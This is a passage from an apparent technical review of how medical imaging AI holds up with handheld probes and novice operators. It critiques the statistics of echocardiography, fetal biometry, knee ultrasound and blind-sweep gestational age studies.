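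Pairing also requires fewer scans. Suppose true values vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each device scans a separate group of n patients, the variance of the average difference between devices is 2 × (10² + 5²)/n, or 250/n. If both devices scan the same n patients, it is 2 × 5²/n, or 50/n. The unpaired study would need five times as many scans for the same precision.

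The order of the scans can still bias the comparison. If an operator always uses the handheld probe first, they already know where to find the heart when they switch to the hospital machine, which makes that machine look better than it is. Randomising the order removes this bias on average, because each device is then equally likely to go second.

Pairing keeps the operator the same, but that operator may not be typical. The difference between two devices may be larger or smaller when a beginner scans than when an expert does. In the optic nerve scans, for example, beginners had far more trouble with one of the five probes than with the others.

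Errors in the reference standard are harder to notice. The reference is often an expert's measurement of the hospital scan. If that scan cuts through the heart at a slightly wrong angle, the expert and the model both measure the wrong slice, and their measurements agree. The model's reading of the handheld scan comes from a different slice, so it may disagree with the expert's measurement even when it is closer to the truth. The comparison then unfairly favors the hospital machine.

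Some paired studies have no reference to compare against. *CATNUS* (2025), a paper on software that outlines parts of the brain on MRI, uses "traveling subjects", volunteers who were scanned on several scanners. Nobody had outlined these scans by hand, so the researchers measured how much each person's volumes varied between scanners. Low variation shows that the software is consistent, but software that made the same mistake on every scanner would also show low variation.

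### Two heart scans at one visit

The largest paired study here is *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* (Campbell, Petrie and colleagues, 2025). It enrolled 867 people at five outpatient sites in Glasgow after their family doctors suspected heart failure. Their median age was 77 and more than half were obese, and obesity makes the heart harder to image. The researchers didn't exclude anyone for poor images.

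An accredited sonographer or cardiologist scanned each patient with a Philips Lumify handheld probe and then, at the same visit, with a cart-based hospital machine. The commercial software Us2.ai analysed both scans. The main measurement was the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A value of 40% or less indicates a form of heart failure for which drugs can roughly halve mortality.

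The output rates were as follows:

| Who measured the scan | Handheld | Cart-based |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | 61% | 77% |
| Human readers, on average | 76% | 77% |

The software lost 16 percentage points on the handheld scans, while the humans lost almost nothing. But the human averages combine readers with different results. Two experts looked at the same handheld scans, and one got an ejection fraction from 83% of them and the other from 69%. The software's drop is easier to interpret because it applies the same rules to every scan. The drop must come from the scans themselves, but scan order could account for some of it because the handheld scan always came first.

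*A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow* (Tromp, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) describes those rules. The software discards a video if it can't identify the view of the heart with enough confidence. It also withholds a result when its outline of the chamber has an unexpected shape or position, when the timing doesn't match the heart's electrical trace, or when the result is physiologically implausible. On research-quality scans that three humans had been able to measure, it returned an ejection fraction 91% of the time. Tromp and colleagues expected a lower rate in ordinary clinics, and the rate in Glasgow was lower.

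When the software returned a number, the device made little difference to its accuracy. Results from handheld scans had a correlation of 0.55 with an expert's reading of the cart scan and an average difference of 5.2 points, compared with 0.61 and 4.2 points for cart scans. This gap may partly reflect an advantage for the cart, since the expert read the cart scan. On the other hand, the handheld results left out more of the difficult patients, which would make the handheld look better. When experts did the scanning, the cheaper device seems mainly to have reduced the number of results, with a much smaller effect on their accuracy.

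### How many weak hearts the software found

The primary test was whether the software could use the handheld scan to identify patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The reference standard was the clinic sonographer's routine measurement on the cart scan. Only 445 of the 867 patients (51%) had both measurements. Among them, sensitivity was 61%, specificity 95% and AUC 0.96. Of the patients the software flagged, 50% had a low ejection fraction (the positive predictive value), and 97% of those it cleared did not (the negative predictive value).

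These rates mean the software found 19 of the 31 patients with a low ejection fraction and wrongly flagged 19 of the 414 others. Because only 31 patients had a low ejection fraction, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 42% to 78%.

Campbell and colleagues lead with overall accuracy. The software classified 93% of patients correctly, but a program that always gave a negative result would have done as well, because 414 of the 445 patients did not have a low ejection fraction. The negative predictive value is also less impressive than it looks, because a negative result only lowered a patient's risk of having a low ejection fraction from 7% to about 3%.

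The AUC is more encouraging because it shows that the software ranked patients well. A clinic could probably find more of the weak hearts by flagging anyone below, say, 45%, though this would also raise more false alarms. Choosing that threshold reliably would take more than 31 cases.

A similar pattern appears with less experienced operators. *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* cites an intensive-care study in which specificity was 90% and sensitivity was 56–70% for the same condition. The Glasgow study doesn't show how novices would perform. Campbell and colleagues think novices would probably get fewer usable scans, but they didn't test this.

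### Counting patients without a result

The 61% sensitivity excludes patients for whom the software gave no result. In the whole study, 41 patients had a low ejection fraction by the clinic's standard measurement. The software found 19 of them, missed 12 and gave no result for 10. If those 10 count as missed, sensitivity is 19 out of 41, or 46%. Three more patients had a low ejection fraction only by a sonographer's visual estimate. Including them would put sensitivity between 43% and 50%, depending on how many of the three the software flagged.

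Whether it is fair to count them as missed depends on what a clinic does with such patients. The clinic's sonographers measured an ejection fraction in 72% of patients, so about 583 patients had a normal or only mildly reduced one. The software gave no result for about 169 of these. The same data then give four different answers:

| Patients without an AI result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
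| Left out | 61% | 95% |
| Sent home as if the scan were normal | 46% | 97% |
| Referred for a full scan | 71% | 68% |
| Counted as errors in both groups | 46% | 68% |

A clinic that refers patients who get no result catches more disease than you would expect from the published sensitivity, but it also sends about a third of patients without the condition for a full scan. The second row better describes a village clinic with nowhere to refer people.

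The last row follows the "intention to diagnose" rule, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends as a conservative approach. A missing result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive otherwise. A clinic has to handle patients without a result before it knows who is ill, so it could not get both the ill and the healthy patients wrong at once. Ma, Suri and Chu found in simulations that the rule underestimates accuracy (*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, 2014), so it works best as a pessimistic bound.

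A study can let readers choose among these rules by reporting six counts instead of the usual four: positive, negative and no result, each for patients with and without the disease. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* reviews methods for handling patients with no result, and describes this layout and an extension for cases where the reference standard also fails. The extension matters in Glasgow, where 28% of patients had no routine ejection fraction and so are missing from the table above.

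The counts also help show whether the missing results are concentrated among sick patients. In Glasgow they weren't, since the software gave no result for 24% of patients with a low ejection fraction and about 29% of the others.

### How "interchangeable" measurements can miss disease

In announcing the early results, the University of Glasgow, in *AI analysis of a handheld device holds potential to speed up detection*, described the method as "comparable" to the gold standard. Campbell and colleagues later concluded that the software's handheld readings were "interchangeable" with experts' readings of cart scans. That conclusion rests on the individual equivalence coefficient:

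IEC = (Q_TR − Q_RR) / (Q_RR / 2)

Q_RR is the average squared difference between two human readings of the same patient. Q_TR is the average squared difference between the software's reading and each human reading. The coefficient is 0 if the software disagrees with the humans as much as they disagree with each other, and negative if it disagrees less.

For handheld scans the coefficient was −0.40 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to −0.16), which means Q_TR was 20% smaller than Q_RR. Campbell and colleagues had required the top of the interval to be below 0.25, a non-inferiority margin they took from Tromp and colleagues. This would allow Q_TR to be up to 12.5% larger than Q_RR. In *Assessing Individual Agreement*, Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber adapted the coefficient from the US regulator's test of whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. That test has a looser margin, allowing values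 up to about 2.5.

Barnhart and colleagues also show what the coefficient depends on:

IEC = [(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_D² + σ_T² − σ_R²] / σ_R²

The first term is the square of the average offset between the new method and the reference, and σ_D² is how much that offset varies from patient to patient. The random errors of the new method and the reference have variances σ_T² and σ_R². Because the coefficient is relative to σ_R², a noisy reference makes the test easier to pass. For example, software with a random error of 6 points and no offset fails against careful readers whose error is 4 points, with a coefficient of (36 − 16)/16 = 1.25. It would pass easily against sloppy readers whose error is 8 points, because the coefficient would drop to (36 − 64)/64 = −0.44.

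The two human readings in Glasgow, one from routine care and the other from a research laboratory, differed by 6.5 points on average. This large disagreement raises Q_RR and lowers the coefficient. The software was also at a disadvantage because it read a different scan from the two humans, who both read the cart recording. When Campbell and colleagues compared the software with two experts reading the same handheld scans, the coefficient was −0.34, so the conclusion doesn't seem to depend much on which human readings are used.

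Software can pass the test and still disagree widely with human readers about individual patients. On the research scans of Tromp and colleagues, the software passed easily for ejection fraction, yet its 95% limits of agreement with human readers were about 17 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. If a human reads a patient's ejection fraction as 35%, and the software's reading varies around that value, it has about a 28% chance of landing above 40%, which counts as a miss. A second human would miss some of these patients too, so judging whether a sensitivity of 61% is poor for this task would require measuring a second sonographer's sensitivity against the first.

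The coefficient is also an average over all 410 patients in Glasgow who had all three readings. Most had healthy ejection fractions, so errors in the few patients with weak hearts have little effect on it. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* explains that interchangeability testing is meant for use when there is no reference standard. This testing measures whether switching methods would add disagreement, not how many sick patients the new method finds.

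Ejection fraction may also be an unusually forgiving measurement. It is a ratio:

ejection fraction = (fullest volume − emptiest volume) / fullest volume

If the handheld makes the chamber look 10% too small at both moments, the error cancels in the ejection fraction. Volumes of 120 and 60 ml give 50%, and so do 108 and 54 ml. The error remains in measurements of chamber size. For the width of the main chamber at its fullest, the software's coefficient was −0.01 on cart scans and 1.73 on handheld scans, where Q_TR was nearly twice Q_RR. Neither result met the margin, though the cart scans came close. A clinic that trusts the software's ejection fraction from a handheld probe therefore shouldn't assume that its other measurements are equally good.

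### Fetal heads on a $1,350 probe

The 2026 study of fetal head circumference by Gao and colleagues is much smaller than the Glasgow study but separates the sources of error more carefully. One sonographer at a clinic in the US state of Georgia scanned each woman with a handheld probe and a hospital machine on the same day. The researchers had trained their network on HC18, a public collection of hospital images from the Netherlands, and ran it unchanged on the handheld images.

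Gao and colleagues began with 32 scans, four of which lacked a usable image or a hospital measurement. They traced the skull by hand on the other 28 handheld images and excluded ten, more than a third, because the tracing differed from the hospital figure by more than 10%. This left 18 for analysis. The discrepancies were all at least 17% in the excluded scans, and none exceeded 8% in the rest. They concluded that the hospital records didn't belong to the ten excluded images, and they logged one case as mislabelled. That seems likely, although a badly angled slice could also cause a large discrepancy, in which case the exclusions removed real failures.

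The network's mean absolute error depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the images and what they compared the answers with:

| Images and comparison | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital images, against labels on the same images | 200 | 2.34 mm |
| Handheld, stretched to fit, against the hospital record | 18 | 49.45 mm |
| Handheld, proportions kept, against the hospital record | 18 | 16.12 mm |
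| Handheld, proportions kept, against a tracing of the same image | 18 | 10.48 mm |
| Handheld, proportions kept, against calipers on the same image | 10 | 8.12 mm |
| The same comparison after adding a constant | 10 | 3.49 mm |

Gao and colleagues say that resizing accounts for about a third of the loss, but by their own figures it accounts for much more. Error rose by 47 mm between the first row and the second, and keeping the proportions removed 33 mm of that. Stretching also made the results unstable. Across five networks that differed only in their random starting points and training order, the average error had a standard deviation of 12 mm on the stretched images, compared with about 0.6 mm when the proportions were kept.

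The remaining rise in error from 2.34 to 16.12 mm may not be due to the cheaper probe alone, because other parts of the comparison also changed. The 2.34 mm comes from different women, since the researchers had only the measurements from the Georgia women's hospital scans and never ran the network on the images. The Georgia scans were also all from the third trimester, when heads are large and the same percentage error is more millimetres. The reference differs too, because the HC18 labels describe the same image the network processed, whereas the hospital record describes a different image from a different machine.

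The hospital record did not closely match what the handheld images showed. The hand tracings differed from it by 10.44 mm on average. In ten women, the sonographer had also placed calipers on the handheld image, and these measurements differed from the hospital record by 14.38 mm. The network's measurements in the same women differed by slightly less, 12.69 mm. Judged against the hospital record, an expert measuring the handheld images would therefore also have appeared to do worse with the new device.

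Comparing the network with a tracing of the same image is fairer, and the loss shrinks from about sevenfold to four and a half times. However, a single non-expert made the tracings and could see the hospital figure while doing so, which may have biased the tracings towards it. The agreement between tracings and records is therefore probably worse than 10.44 mm suggests.

### Correcting the offset and retraining

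Gao and colleagues corrected the steady offset between the network's measurements and the sonographer's caliper measurements. They estimated the offset from nine women, added it to the network's measurement for the tenth, and repeated this for each woman in turn. The error fell from 8.12 to 3.49 mm. The 95% limits of agreement were then within ±3%, about as close as one person gets when measuring the same images twice.

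Adding a constant in the same way made agreement with the hospital record worse, raising the error from 15.74 to 17.43 mm. (The 15.74 is slightly below 16.12 because here the researchers averaged the five networks' answers before calculating the error.) The disagreement with the hospital was nearly all scatter, which a constant can't remove, and two outliers distorted the estimate of the constant. A clinic could therefore calibrate the network to match its own sonographer without getting any closer to the referral hospital's measurements.

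Retraining the network on handheld images helped even less. The researchers used between two and 27 images with tracings, and always tested the network on a woman whose image they had left out. With two images, the error against the tracings rose from 9.49 to 11.79 mm, and the share of errors above 40 mm against the hospital record rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. The average error against the hospital record also rose, from 17.06 to 18.38 mm, but this increase could be due to chance.

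The likely reason is overfitting. Every version got 600 training steps, so a network trained on two images processed the same two heads hundreds of times and lost some of what it had learned from about 800 hospital images. Fewer steps might have done less harm, so the result is stronger evidence against this training recipe than against small datasets in general. SonoBase, for example, improved with five to ten labelled cases.

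From four images upwards, each doubling of the training set reduced the error by about 0.75 mm. But the lowest error against the hospital record, 15.69 mm with 16 images, was only 1.37 mm better than with no retraining (95% confidence interval from 0.51 mm worse to 3.25 mm better). With 18 women, the study could detect only improvements of about 3 mm or more, so it can't show that local retraining is useless. It also covered only one probe and one operator.

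### The same knees in training and testing

Paired scans can also overstate a model's performance if the same people appear in its training data. Kimbowa, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *MonoUNet*, trained small networks to outline the cartilage on knee ultrasound scans. Their data included scans of 71 healthy volunteers, taken with both a cart-based machine and a Clarius handheld probe at the same visit. The training collection included the cart images of these volunteers, so a network tested on the handheld images had usually been trained on images of the same people's knees.

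A second collection came from a portable laptop-based machine at another site, with different volunteers. This makes it possible to compare two versions of each network on the same handheld images. The figures are the average overlap between the network's outline and a human's:

| Network | Trained on cart images, same people | Trained on laptop-machine images, other people |
|---|---|---|
| UNeXt | 91.0% | 38.5% |
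| Med-NCA | 91.7% | 71.9% |
| CMUNeXt-S | 93.2% | 73.3% |
| TinyU-Net | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| MonoUNet | 93.8% | 94.1% |

In the first column, switching to a handheld probe seems to barely lower performance, given that two human annotators who redid some of the outlines reached 92% to 93%. In the second column, four of the five networks do worse, three of them much worse. Kimbowa and colleagues attribute the good results in the first column partly to the shared volunteers. That overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the cart collection was also three times as large and came from the same site as the handheld images. For a fair test with such pairs, researchers should keep both of a person's scans out of training. They could then compare each knee's cartilage thickness on the two machines, which Kimbowa and colleagues don't report.

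MonoUNet, their own design, stayed accurate in both columns. It has only 1,390 adjustable numbers, few enough to run on a handheld device. Part of its input comes from filters that respond to the shape of a brightness pattern, such as an edge, much more than to how bright the pattern is. Gain and manufacturers' processing mostly change brightness, so these filters should be less sensitive to the device. A simpler version without the filters reached 89.3% when trained on the laptop-machine images. Adding a single filter raised this to 92.1%, and the full design, which also trains on rotated and rescaled images, reached 94.1%.

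On a third device, a Viatom handheld, MonoUNet scored 93%, while the other four networks trained on laptop-machine images scored only 5% to 40%. But those 400 images were video frames from a single volunteer, and the operator had deliberately tilted the probe in some of them. The low scores may therefore reflect the poor technique or the particular volunteer as well as the new device.

An ordinary network with 46 million parameters, trained on the laptop-machine images, reached 93.8% on the Clarius images, almost the same as MonoUNet. The handheld images evidently contained enough information to outline the cartilage, so the large losses in the second column have as much to do with the compact networks and how Kimbowa and colleagues trained them as with the probe.

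## Varying operator and device together

A paired comparison of two devices usually keeps the operator the same, so it can't show whether a cheap probe reduces a novice's accuracy more than a sonographer's. Researchers have to vary both the operator and the device to find out. The simplest design has four cells, pairing each type of operator (sonographer or novice) with each type of device (hospital machine or cheap probe).

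Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues (2022), in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, reported results for all four combinations of operator and device. The team, mainly from Google and universities in North Carolina and Zambia, built one model that estimates gestational age (how far along a pregnancy is) and another that detects malpresentation (when the fetus isn't lying head down). Their study was early and unusually explicit about who scanned and with which device, but the results for the four combinations are easy to misread.

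### How blind sweeps work

Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by biometry. They find standard views of the fetal head, abdomen and thigh bone, measure each structure, and convert the measurements into an age. Learning to do this takes months of supervised practice. Gao and colleagues report that access to skilled operators for pregnancy scans is less than 30% in South Asia.

Blind sweeps remove the need to find the views. In the protocol that Gomes and colleagues used, the operator sweeps the probe across the abdomen six times, three vertically and three horizontally, and the software interprets the video. The novices were Zambian midwives with eight hours of training in the sweeps. Each sweep took them about ten seconds, and all six took about a minute.

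The operator still affects the images through the probe's speed, its contact with the skin and how closely it follows the sweep path. *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (2026) notes that operators with minimal training may well depart from the protocol.

Kumari and Meena trace the idea of using AI on novices' sweeps to the work in Ethiopia, in which van den Heuvel and colleagues trained networks to find the fetal head in the sweeps and estimate its circumference. Gomes and colleagues' network estimates gestational age directly from the video, without measuring the head, so it can use anything in the video that changes as a fetus grows.

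### From video to an age in days

An earlier version of the paper, *AI system for fetal ultrasound in low-resource settings* (2022), explains that the software first resizes every frame so that each pixel covers a thirtieth of a centimetre. It gets the original scale from data that the ultrasound device stores with the video. Without this step, the same fetus would look smaller whenever the operator chose a greater depth. The researchers found that resizing improved performance "dramatically" on their tuning data, which fits the large errors that Gao and colleagues got from careless resizing.

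The software then cuts each sweep into clips of 24 frames, about a second each. A compact image network extracts features from each frame, and a second network carries information forward from frame to frame. After the last frame it returns two numbers, the logarithm of the gestational age and a variance, which is the squared error the network expects to make on that clip. The researchers trained both outputs together by minimising

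loss = Σ [ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² / g(xᵢ) + log g(xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a clip, yᵢ is the logarithm of the true age, f(xᵢ) is the network's estimate of yᵢ, and g(xᵢ) is the predicted variance. A larger predicted variance reduces the penalty for an error in the first term but increases the second term. If clips of a certain kind have an average squared error of s, the loss for them is lowest when g equals s, so the network learns to predict how large its error is likely to be.

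Most clips in a blind sweep are poor views, and some don't show the fetus at all. To combine them, the software weights each clip by the inverse of its predicted variance:

x̄ = Σ(x_c / σ_c²) / Σ(1 / σ_c²)

The age estimate from clip c is x_c, and σ_c² is its predicted variance after conversion from logarithms back to days. Suppose two clips give 190 and 200 days, each with an expected error of 4 days, and a third gives 230 days with an expected error of 20 days. The plain average is 206.7 days, but the weighted average is 195.7 days because the third clip has one twenty-fifth the weight of each of the others.

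This should especially help novices, since a sweep that drifts off course for a few seconds does little harm if the network assigns those seconds a high variance. But inverse-variance weighting works best when the clips' errors are independent and average out to zero. If something about the operator or the probe makes the network underestimate age by a few days on every clip, the weighted average will be too low as well.

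The inverse of the predicted variance also serves as a feedback score. Error was lower on clips with high scores, so an app could prompt the operator to repeat a low-scoring sweep.

Gomes and colleagues also tried using only the two sweeps that had worked best on the tuning data. This took about 20 seconds and raised the average error by just 0.1 to 0.2 days in each of the four cells. *Determining Fetal Orientations From Blind Sweep Ultrasound Video* (2025) similarly found that one vertical sweep, particularly along the midline, was usually enough to determine which way the fetus was lying.

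### The simple reading of the four cells

The standard devices were SonoSite and GE machines, and the low-cost device was a Butterfly iQ handheld probe. The table gives the mean absolute error in days, with the number of women in brackets. The effects are simple differences between these errors.

| | Standard device | Low-cost device | Device effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonographer | 3.8 (406) | 3.3 (104) | −0.5 |
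| Novice | 4.4 (112) | 5.0 (56) | +0.6 |
| Operator effect | +0.6 | +1.7 | |

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here it is the device effect for novices minus the device effect for sonographers:

interaction = (5.0 − 4.4) − (3.3 − 3.8) = 1.1 days

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the cheap probe makes sonographers slightly more accurate and novices slightly less accurate. One could easily invent an explanation, such as that experts know how to get good images from weak hardware.

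The samples are too small to establish an interaction between operator and device. If the cells are treated as independent samples, the standard deviations that Gomes and colleagues report give the interaction a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 2.5 days. This interval is only approximate because some women were in both device groups, but it includes zero, so the interaction could easily be due to chance. The main problem is that the four cells contain different sets of women, which a larger sample wouldn't have solved.

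### Different women in each cell

Every woman also had standard biometry, and a sonographer with a standard machine always did it, regardless of who made the blind sweeps or with what. If the cells held similar women, the biometry error should have been about the same in all four. It wasn't:

| Who swept, and with what | AI error | Biometry error | AI minus biometry (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
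| Sonographer, standard | 3.8 | 5.2 | −1.4 (−1.8 to −0.9) |
| Sonographer, low-cost | 3.3 | 3.8 | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.1) |
| Novice, standard | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.5) |
| Novice, low-cost | 5.0 | 4.7 | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.7) |

Among the women whom sonographers scanned, biometry was 1.4 days more accurate in the low-cost group than in the standard group, a gap too large to be due to chance. Usable low-cost scans only became available later in the study. Gomes and colleagues describe the women who had them as representative of the full set, but the biometry suggests that their pregnancies were easier to date. These women may have been scanned earlier in pregnancy, when errors are smaller. Easier dating could have made the low-cost probe look better than the hospital machine.

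Subtracting the biometry error removes the interaction between operator and device. The AI's error relative to biometry worsens by 0.8 days with the low-cost probe, whether sonographers or novices use it.

The estimated interaction of zero doesn't prove that the two factors act separately, because its interval extends nearly two days on either side. The subtraction also assumes that a hard-to-date pregnancy is equally hard for both methods, but the AI's accuracy deteriorated less than biometry's late in pregnancy. If the women with low-cost scans really were earlier in pregnancy, the subtraction exaggerates the harm from the probe.

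The operator effect is even harder to interpret, because the novices worked only in Zambia and the main sonographer test set came entirely from North Carolina. Comparing the two groups of operators therefore also compares two countries. The women scanned by novices had a larger share of their visits in the third trimester (71% compared with 58%), which alone would raise the error.

The reference standard differed too. In North Carolina, doctors dated pregnancies by combining ultrasound with the date of the last menstrual period or, after fertility treatment, the date of that treatment. In Zambia, the researchers used only the first ultrasound scan, because many women came for care late in pregnancy and the date of the last period was less reliable. Ultrasound dating is less accurate later in pregnancy, so some of the measured error in Zambia probably came from the reference standard.

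The direction of the errors supports this. With novices and the low-cost probe, the AI's estimates were 3.8 days too young on average, but the sonographers' biometry was also 3.4 days too young in the same cell. The biometry involved neither the midwives nor their probe, so they can't account for most of the AI's offset.

### What the paired scans and the regression add

The study also gives a cleaner estimate of the device effect, from 155 women who had sweeps with both kinds of device. The error was 0.45 days larger with the low-cost device (95% interval 0.0 to 0.9).

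These 155 must be nearly all of the 160 women with low-cost sweeps. If the simple subtractions in the first table were right, the average device effect among those 160 would be about −0.1 days, a tiny advantage for the low-cost probe. Comparing each woman with herself gives a small disadvantage instead. But the paired estimate combines both groups of operators, and about two thirds of the women with low-cost sweeps had a sonographer, so it is weak evidence about whether novices lose more accuracy with the low-cost probe.

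Gomes and colleagues also fitted a regression to all the test visits from both groups. In outline, it was

size of error = a + b · age + c · (low-cost device) + d · (novice) + patient effect + visit effect + noise

The regression includes patient and visit effects because scans of the same woman tend to have similar errors. The device term c was 0.67 days (P = 0.001), so the low-cost probe slightly reduced accuracy in the regression, as it did in the paired comparison. The operator term d was not statistically significant (P = 0.119).

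These estimates don't show that only the device matters. Many women had scans with both devices, which makes c fairly precise, but the regression can estimate d only by comparing different women. Adjusting for gestational age doesn't separate the effect of novice operators from the effect of scanning in Zambia, so d combines the two. If the Zambian women were easier to scan for reasons other than gestational age, that could have hidden a real loss in performance from the midwives' technique.

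The regression as described also has no interaction term. It assumes that the low-cost probe adds the same error for a midwife as for a sonographer, so it can't test whether that is true. Testing this would take one more term, e · (low-cost device) · (novice), and probably many more than 56 women in the last cell.

### Which results met the one-day margin

Before the study, Gomes and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 1.0 day. The AI would pass if its mean absolute error was less than a day worse than that of biometry. Sonographers with standard devices passed easily, and so did two pooled groups:

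| Group | AI minus biometry, in days | 95% interval | Whole interval below 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All novice sweeps | −0.6 | −1.7 to 0.5 | Yes |
| All low-cost sweeps | −0.21 | −0.87 to 0.44 | Yes |
| Novice with low-cost device | +0.4 | −1.0 to 1.7 | No |

The last row shows novices using low-cost devices, the combination a rural clinic would use. Here the AI could be worse than biometry by more than a day, although the result isn't evidence that it is worse at all. Pooling the results hides this possibility, because the low-cost group contains almost twice as many sonographer scans as novice scans, and novices did most of their scans on standard machines.

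The pooled figure for novices, −0.6, is also puzzling because it should lie between the figures for the two devices, −0.4 and +0.4. The researchers drew one visit per woman at random for each analysis, so different visits may explain some of the discrepancy.

Settling the question for novices with low-cost probes would take a much larger group. If the true difference were 0.4 days and results varied as much as they did here, a study would need about 570 women for an 80% chance of meeting the margin. If there were no true difference, about 200 would be enough.

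Even a clear pass wouldn't show that the AI stayed as accurate when the operator or device changed, because the margin compares the AI with biometry, not with its own best performance. With sonographers and standard machines, the AI's error was 1.4 days smaller than biometry's, so it could have grown by more than two days and still been within a day of biometry's. The paired comparison better supports the researchers' view that the choice of device made no clinically significant difference, because the upper end of its interval is an average loss of accuracy of 0.9 days.

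### Fetal position

The second model detects fetal malpresentation, meaning any position other than head down. Near birth, 3–4% of fetuses are malpresented, which makes delivery riskier. The researchers set the operating threshold on tuning data so that sensitivity and specificity were equal, then applied it unchanged to third-trimester scans. The reference standard was a sonographer's judgement using a standard machine.

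| Sweeps | Women | Malpresented | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 613 | 65 | 0.977 | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Standard device | 598 | 65 | 0.980 | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Low-cost device | 213 | 29 | 0.970 | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonographer | 424 | 43 | 0.972 | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Novice | 189 | 21 | 0.992 | 100% | 95.2% |

When novices did the scanning, the model found all 21 cases, a sensitivity of 100% with a 95% interval from 84% to 100%. With the low-cost device, it found 27 of 29, with an interval from 77% to 99%. These results don't show that novices do better than sonographers. The difference comes from four missed cases among the sonographers' 43, and measuring sensitivity to a rare finding takes far more cases than this.

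Specificity was estimated from more women than sensitivity, and it was lower for the novices. The percentages correspond to about 8 false alarms among 168 women with a head-down fetus, compared with 5 among 381 for sonographers. An upward shift in the scores, with the ranking unchanged, would explain the higher sensitivity, lower specificity and undiminished AUC. The groups again differ in country as well as operator, so the midwives' technique may not be the cause.

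If 1,000 women near term were scanned and 35 had a malpresented fetus, the novices' specificity would result in about 46 false alarms and the sonographers' in about 13. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if they only lead to confirmatory scans, but they could be a serious burden where the nearest scanner is a day's journey away.

Gomes and colleagues report results for fetal position by operator and by device, but not by both at once. The low-cost row and the novice row both include the scans that novices made with the low-cost probe, but readers cannot separate out those scans or calculate an interaction between operator and device.

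### What was new to the model

How much these results show about new devices depends on the model's training data. None of the midwives' sweeps were in that data, and the women they scanned were only in the tuning and test sets. The study was therefore a true test of a frozen model with new operators, though the researchers used a tenth of those women for tuning.

The training data probably included sweeps from the low-cost probe. The researchers report excluding novices' sweeps from the training data but don't mention excluding any by device. They assigned the other women to training, tuning or testing at random, and about a quarter of those in the sonographer test set had low-cost sweeps. A similar share of the women in the training set should have had them, unless someone removed those sweeps.

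If so, the 0.45-day loss applies to a cheaper device that was included in the model's training data, and the loss on an unfamiliar device could be much larger. The cervical network that classified no phone photographs as normal had trained only on images from other cameras. The small loss in the sweep study therefore doesn't contradict that failure, and may show that including the new device in training can keep the loss small. The comparison is loose, though, because dating a fetus and grading a cervix are very different tasks.

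Gomes and colleagues cite a separate model that an overlapping team built from the same project's sweeps. In that study, the sonographers' protocol called for sweeps with both a standard machine and the low-cost Butterfly probe, which makes it more likely that both models' training data included the Butterfly. The novice test was larger, with 249 Zambian women, each scanned by a midwife using the low-cost probe. The model's average error was 4.9 days, compared with 5.4 for biometry, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 0.1 days.

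That is better evidence that novices with a low-cost probe can match biometry than the result from the 56 women in the smallest cell, though the two groups of women may overlap. It also compares the model with dating by the last menstrual period, which most Zambian clinics have to rely on. That method was off by 17.4 days on average, so an extra half a day of error from the probe would matter little.

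But this test is less useful for finding the source of the remaining error, because its novices used only one device. They also didn't have to choose the imaging depth, which the protocol set according to the height of the uterus. Since sonographers also swept women in the project, researchers could have compared a midwife's and a sonographer's sweeps of the same woman with the same probe. That would separate the operator's effect from the country's, which neither set of published results does.

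Later clinic studies paired novice operators with low-cost probes from the start. These include a study of 400 women listed in UNC School of Medicine's *famli publications* and one in Chicago and Nairobi covered by AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*.

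## Prospective accuracy studies with novice operators

In a prospective accuracy study, novices scan new patients with the device a clinic would use, and researchers compare the software's result with a reference standard that depends on neither the novice nor the software. This tests the operator, device and software together, under conditions closer to real use than those of tests on stored images or paired scans by experts. It is less useful for finding the cause of an error, because an unsteady sweep, a weak probe and a poorly trained network can all lead to the same wrong result.

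### Dating 400 pregnancies

*Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age* (Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this kind with 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The study used the blind-sweep model that had roughly matched biometry in the earlier test on 249 Zambian women, now built into the software of a handheld probe, the Butterfly iQ+. The operators had no previous ultrasound training. They received one day of training and spent half of it scanning patients under supervision.

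The software made several choices that a novice might get wrong. The operator measured and entered the height of the uterus, which the software used to set the depth, gain and number of sweeps. The software played an animation of the probe's path but never showed the live ultrasound image. If a sweep fell below a quality threshold, the operator had to repeat it.

For the reference standard, sonographers measured the length of the fetus from head to bottom with a vaginal probe before 14 weeks, when ultrasound dating is most accurate. Each woman then came back on randomly chosen dates, so that the visits covered the rest of the pregnancy evenly. At each visit, a novice made the sweeps without seeing the AI's estimate, and a sonographer then did standard biometry on a hospital machine. Neither of them knew the reference age. The table gives the mean absolute errors in days:

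| Weeks of pregnancy | Women | Novice with AI | Sonographer | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–27 | 399 | 3.19 | 3.03 | +0.16 (−0.14 to 0.45) |
| 28–36 | 359 | 6.07 | 7.12 | −1.06 (−1.72 to −0.40) |
| 37–40 | 175 | 11.54 | 9.10 | +2.43 (1.19 to 3.68) |

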